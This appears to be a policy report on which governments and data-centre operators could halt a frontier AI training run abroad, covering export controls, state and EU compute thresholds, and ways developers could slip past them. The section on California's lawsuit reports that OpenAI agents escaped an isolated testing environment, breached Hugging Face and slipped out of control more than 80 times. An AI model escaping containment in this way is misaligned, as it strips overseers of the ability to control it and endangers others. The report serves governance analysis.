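Suppose a Chinese developer rents the chips in Johor from a Singaporean operator. Malaysian police could search the site with a warrant, and the authorities could try to get the national utility, Tenaga Nasional, to disconnect it. But Malaysia's trade ministry lacks proper records of who uses advanced chips, so the government might not know about the run until another country told it. Singapore could demand information from the operator.

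China's government could probably stop the run fastest, because the developer's managers and engineers are likely to be in China. It could also demand the developer's records. It is unclear whether it would use these powers to help a foreign government.

The United States has little direct power over the developer, so it puts pressure on chip suppliers and data centres. A data centre's chip suppliers need a licence if it provides more than a set amount of computing capacity to Chinese-headquartered customers. The run in the example would use about 130 times that amount. A supplier that knowingly broke the rule could face criminal charges, or a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction.

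Malaysia also has reason to cooperate. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Commerce Department threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls. It could also temporarily ban exports to the people and companies involved.

These measures may still be too slow to stop a run already underway. Data centres that already had Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. After that, those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted by Morrison Foerster. A three-month run that began in mid-November 2026 would finish before the deadline.

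The developer could also move the finished model to China and run it there, even if the chips that trained it stayed in Malaysia under American restrictions. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule formally withdrew the Biden administration's January 2025 control on exports of model weights, which the Trump administration had never enforced.

### American operators in other countries

When an American company operates a data centre abroad, the US government can order that company to act in a country where its own agents cannot. Richardson and colleagues estimated how common this is from a list they compiled of 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion in total. They stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024. They used an AI search tool to ask the same question about each of 193 countries, searched further where it found nothing clear, and reviewed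 every entry by hand. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services from it.

| Operator | Share of projects (%) | Share of investment (%) | Share of investment in AI projects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18 | 48 | 56 |
| Chinese | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Domestic, outside China | 10 | 11 | 19 |
| Other foreign | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Not identified | 53 | 36 | 25 |

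American companies operated fewer than one in five projects but accounted for almost half of the investment, because their projects were much larger. Chinese companies accounted for about 1 per cent of the investment outside China.

Richardson and colleagues combined these results with an industry estimate that 54 per cent of the world's data centre capacity was in the United States. Adding 48 per cent of the remainder suggests that the US government could claim jurisdiction over about 76 per cent of world capacity, based on either the site's location or its operator. The figure for AI data centres is 80 per cent.

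The estimate is rough. Few projects published their number of chips, so the study uses investment as a proxy for computing capacity. It also did not identify an operator for 53 per cent of projects. If American companies ran all of those, the 76 per cent would rise to about 93 per cent. The true figure could also be lower than 76 per cent, because information about Chinese data centres is scarce.

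The method may also favour American companies. The search question covered "sovereign compute" projects, including partnerships with large companies, and the search for operators began from a list of well-known cloud providers, so Microsoft would have been easier to identify than a small local firm. The data also predates the UAE–US AI Campus and much of the growth in Johor.

A government that can claim jurisdiction is not guaranteed cooperation. Richardson and colleagues expect the United States would probably have to negotiate its claims with host countries. They found neither an American nor a Chinese operator for some large investments in India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa. For these investments, the United States would have to rely on export controls or agreements with the host governments.

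Unlike a distant government, an operator that cooperates can record which customer uses which chips and for how long, check a developer's account of a training run against those records, and suspend the customer's access. It may be able to do this without entering the building or asking the host country for help.

How much an operator knows about the computing at its site depends on its business. A cloud company that owns the chips can measure their use. Equinix, which the study counts as an American operator, mainly rents space to customers who bring their own equipment. It could disconnect a customer but might know little about what the machines were computing. If a developer runs its own site, as xAI does in Memphis, no separate company is there to check its statements.

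### What the host country gains

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that countries where developers train and run models will have "a substantial say" over which safety evaluations are required and which uses are allowed. They expect the developers' home countries to have the first claim. A host country can more easily inspect, regulate and negotiate with a company that has invested heavily within its borders than one that serves it from abroad.

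Hosting a data centre may give a country only limited control. If a foreign company operates the site, the host country does not automatically control the models trained there, and it still depends on foreign suppliers for chips and updates.

These points are compatible, because a government can have the power to stop a training run without being able to take over the model. The UAE could cut off electricity to OpenAI's cluster, but this would not give it the model's weights or the engineers who understand it. It could threaten to close the site unless OpenAI accepted its safety tests, but it could also use that threat to demand fewer safeguards, or access for its security services.

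Brookings treats the host government's influence mainly as a risk to the United States. It warns that host governments may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change their operations, and that even close allies' laws may conflict with American interests. It plans to compare these powers across countries in later papers. It expects the risks to depend on the site's operator and use as well as its location.

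A government can also have legal authority over a site without knowing what happens inside it. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) distinguishes "legal sovereignty", which concerns jurisdiction and ownership, from "operational sovereignty", the practical ability to observe a system and act on what it is doing. Malaysia has legal authority over every data centre in Johor, but without records of who uses the chips it has limited practical control. The American operator of a site in Abu Dhabi could have more practical control over a training run than the Emirati government, though the government could change that by sending in the police or cutting the power.

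### Laws that apply wherever the computers are

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act impose duties on frontier developers even when their computers are outside the regulator's jurisdiction. All three laws use a compute threshold to identify the models that need the most attention.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; Commission enforcement from August 2026 |
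| Compute threshold (operations) | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^25 |
| Deadline to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The dates and fines in the EU column apply to general-purpose models, not to the high-risk systems that other parts of the Act cover.

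California's SB 53 was the first American law to regulate frontier developers, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. It covers developers once they start training a model that will exceed the law's threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, so some of the law applies before a model's release.

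SB 53 lets the attorney general seek fines but creates no licence that the state could refuse or withdraw. It also leaves developers to write their own safety rules. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that accused OpenAI of violating the law, told Fortune (2026) that its minimum standard was "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

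New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, covers frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state. It also creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. A developer that trains its model in Texas or Abu Dhabi could still come under the law by offering the model to New Yorkers.

The **European Union's** AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, including companies based elsewhere. If training a model takes more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. The Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model, require the developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the market.

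In any of the four settings, these powers would be useful against a developer that wanted European customers. They would not let Commission officials enter a building in Texas or have its power cut. A Chinese developer that trained a model in Johor and used it only in China could probably avoid all three laws.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California has also shown that a state can use older laws against a developer, including over models still in testing. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI's agents had escaped from a supposedly isolated testing environment.

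The first page of California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and endangered people by testing models it knew were dangerous. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct.

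These claims concern the behaviour of a company based in San Francisco, so they do not depend on where its servers are. Bonta could have made much the same case if the agents had been running in Abu Dhabi, although evidence might have been harder to collect there. Other states can also put pressure on OpenAI without hosting its computers. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General, describes a group of 15 states that demanded information about the incident.

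OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. It told Boone that it had strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports, and that it would keep sharing information with Bonta's office.

California Attorney General Bonta disputes how much OpenAI has shared. He says the company answered subpoenas with a little public information, some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI did admit that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If he is right about the subpoenas, even the state where a developer has its headquarters can struggle to learn what happened.

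The suit also came nearly four months after OpenAI disclosed the incident, so the three-month run in the example would have finished before California went to court. Governments can act faster when they have a clear rule to enforce and the company complies, as when Ireland's data protection regulator got X to suspend its use of Europeans' posts for AI training within days of going to court.

### Why compute thresholds can miss frontier models

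Compute thresholds appeal to lawmakers because a developer can estimate how much computation a training run will use before it starts, but may not know what the model can do until after training. However, developers keep getting the same capability from less computation, as the falling cost of matching GPT-2 suggests, so a fixed threshold can miss newer models.

Suppose the developer in the example found a more efficient method and trained an equally dangerous model with 8 × 10^25 operations. The model would fall below the thresholds in California and New York but would use eight times the European one. If the developer had trained other models above 10^26 operations, it would remain a frontier developer under SB 53, but it would not have to publish for this model the safety information that the law requires for each new frontier model.

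Developers can reduce training computation with better algorithms and data, or by training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. They can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each question, and this computation does not count as training. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward its threshold, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold just by dividing training into stages.

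Lawmakers could lower the thresholds, but the rules would then cover more models that pose little danger. The EU partly avoids this problem because the European Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as a systemic risk if its capabilities or reach justify it. California may also revise its definition, since SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend any changes by 1 January 2027 and each year after.

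The American chip rule is instead based on the combined speed of the chips that a Chinese customer can use at one time. A customer limited to about 760 H100s, working at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, would need about a year to perform 10^25 operations and more than ten years to perform 10^26. For a customer that uses a single data centre, the rule is therefore much stricter than the laws on frontier models. A customer could try to avoid it by renting fewer chips from each of several unconnected operators, which might not know about the other rentals.

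### Training spread over several sites

Now suppose the American developer splits its run equally between Texas, Abu Dhabi and Johor. Each site performs about 10^26 operations, and each host government can see at most a third of the work. An official with good records of local chip use might not realise that the other two sites were training the same model. The laws in California, New York and Europe count the total computation, but their regulators would depend largely on the developer to report it.

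Whether one host could stop the run depends partly on how closely training is synchronised across the sites. Cruzes considers training hard to relocate because thousands of chips must exchange results within tight time limits. If the three sites were closely synchronised, a power cut in Abu Dhabi could halt training at the other two.

The halt might be short, because developers regularly save copies of a model during training so that they can recover from breakdowns. The data needed to resume training a model with 2 trillion weights might take up about 30 terabytes, which a connection of 100 gigabits a second could send to another site in about 40 minutes. The developer could then continue on the remaining two thirds of its chips, and the rest of the run would take about 50% longer.

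Few sites have enough spare chips to take over an entire training run. A developer with only one large site would be in serious trouble if the host government closed it, but one with several could treat the closure as a delay. The United States would have a better chance of stopping all three parts, since it could give a single order to the developer.

The November chip rule counts linked data centres together, so a Chinese developer that joined several sites for one training run might bring them all under it. But the supplier needs a licence only if it knows how the chips will be used, and an operator that rented out a small cluster might not know that its customer had connected it to others.

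### If the host country refuses to cooperate

If the UAE refused to let American officials inspect an Emirati developer's training run, the United States would have no quick legal way to gain access. It could make a formal request for evidence, but such requests are slow even between willing governments. A 2013 review for President Obama found that the United States took about ten months on average to answer the requests it received. Trade restrictions might persuade the UAE to cooperate sooner, but they would risk pushing it towards China.

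The United States would have more options if the developer and operator were American, since they could stop the chips remotely without the host's help as long as they controlled the machines. If Emirati forces took over the building and disconnected it from the companies' networks, an American court order would no longer affect the chips. The UAE would still need usable weights and skilled engineers to continue the run, and it would soon need American software and spare parts.

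If Emirati officials thought that OpenAI was training a dangerous model in Abu Dhabi, they could close the site, but they would need American help to stop the company from continuing in Texas. The US government might refuse. The Justice Department's defence of xAI's turbines suggests that a government may protect a developer whose work it considers important to national security.

The United States has the most leverage over a foreign site before the chips are exported. As a condition of supply, it could require the right to inspect the site, keep records of large training runs and order a shutdown. A 2025 Just Security article said that each side's leverage in the Gulf deals would shift over time. Once a host has hundreds of thousands of working chips, refusing to send more can slow its next training run but cannot stop the current one.
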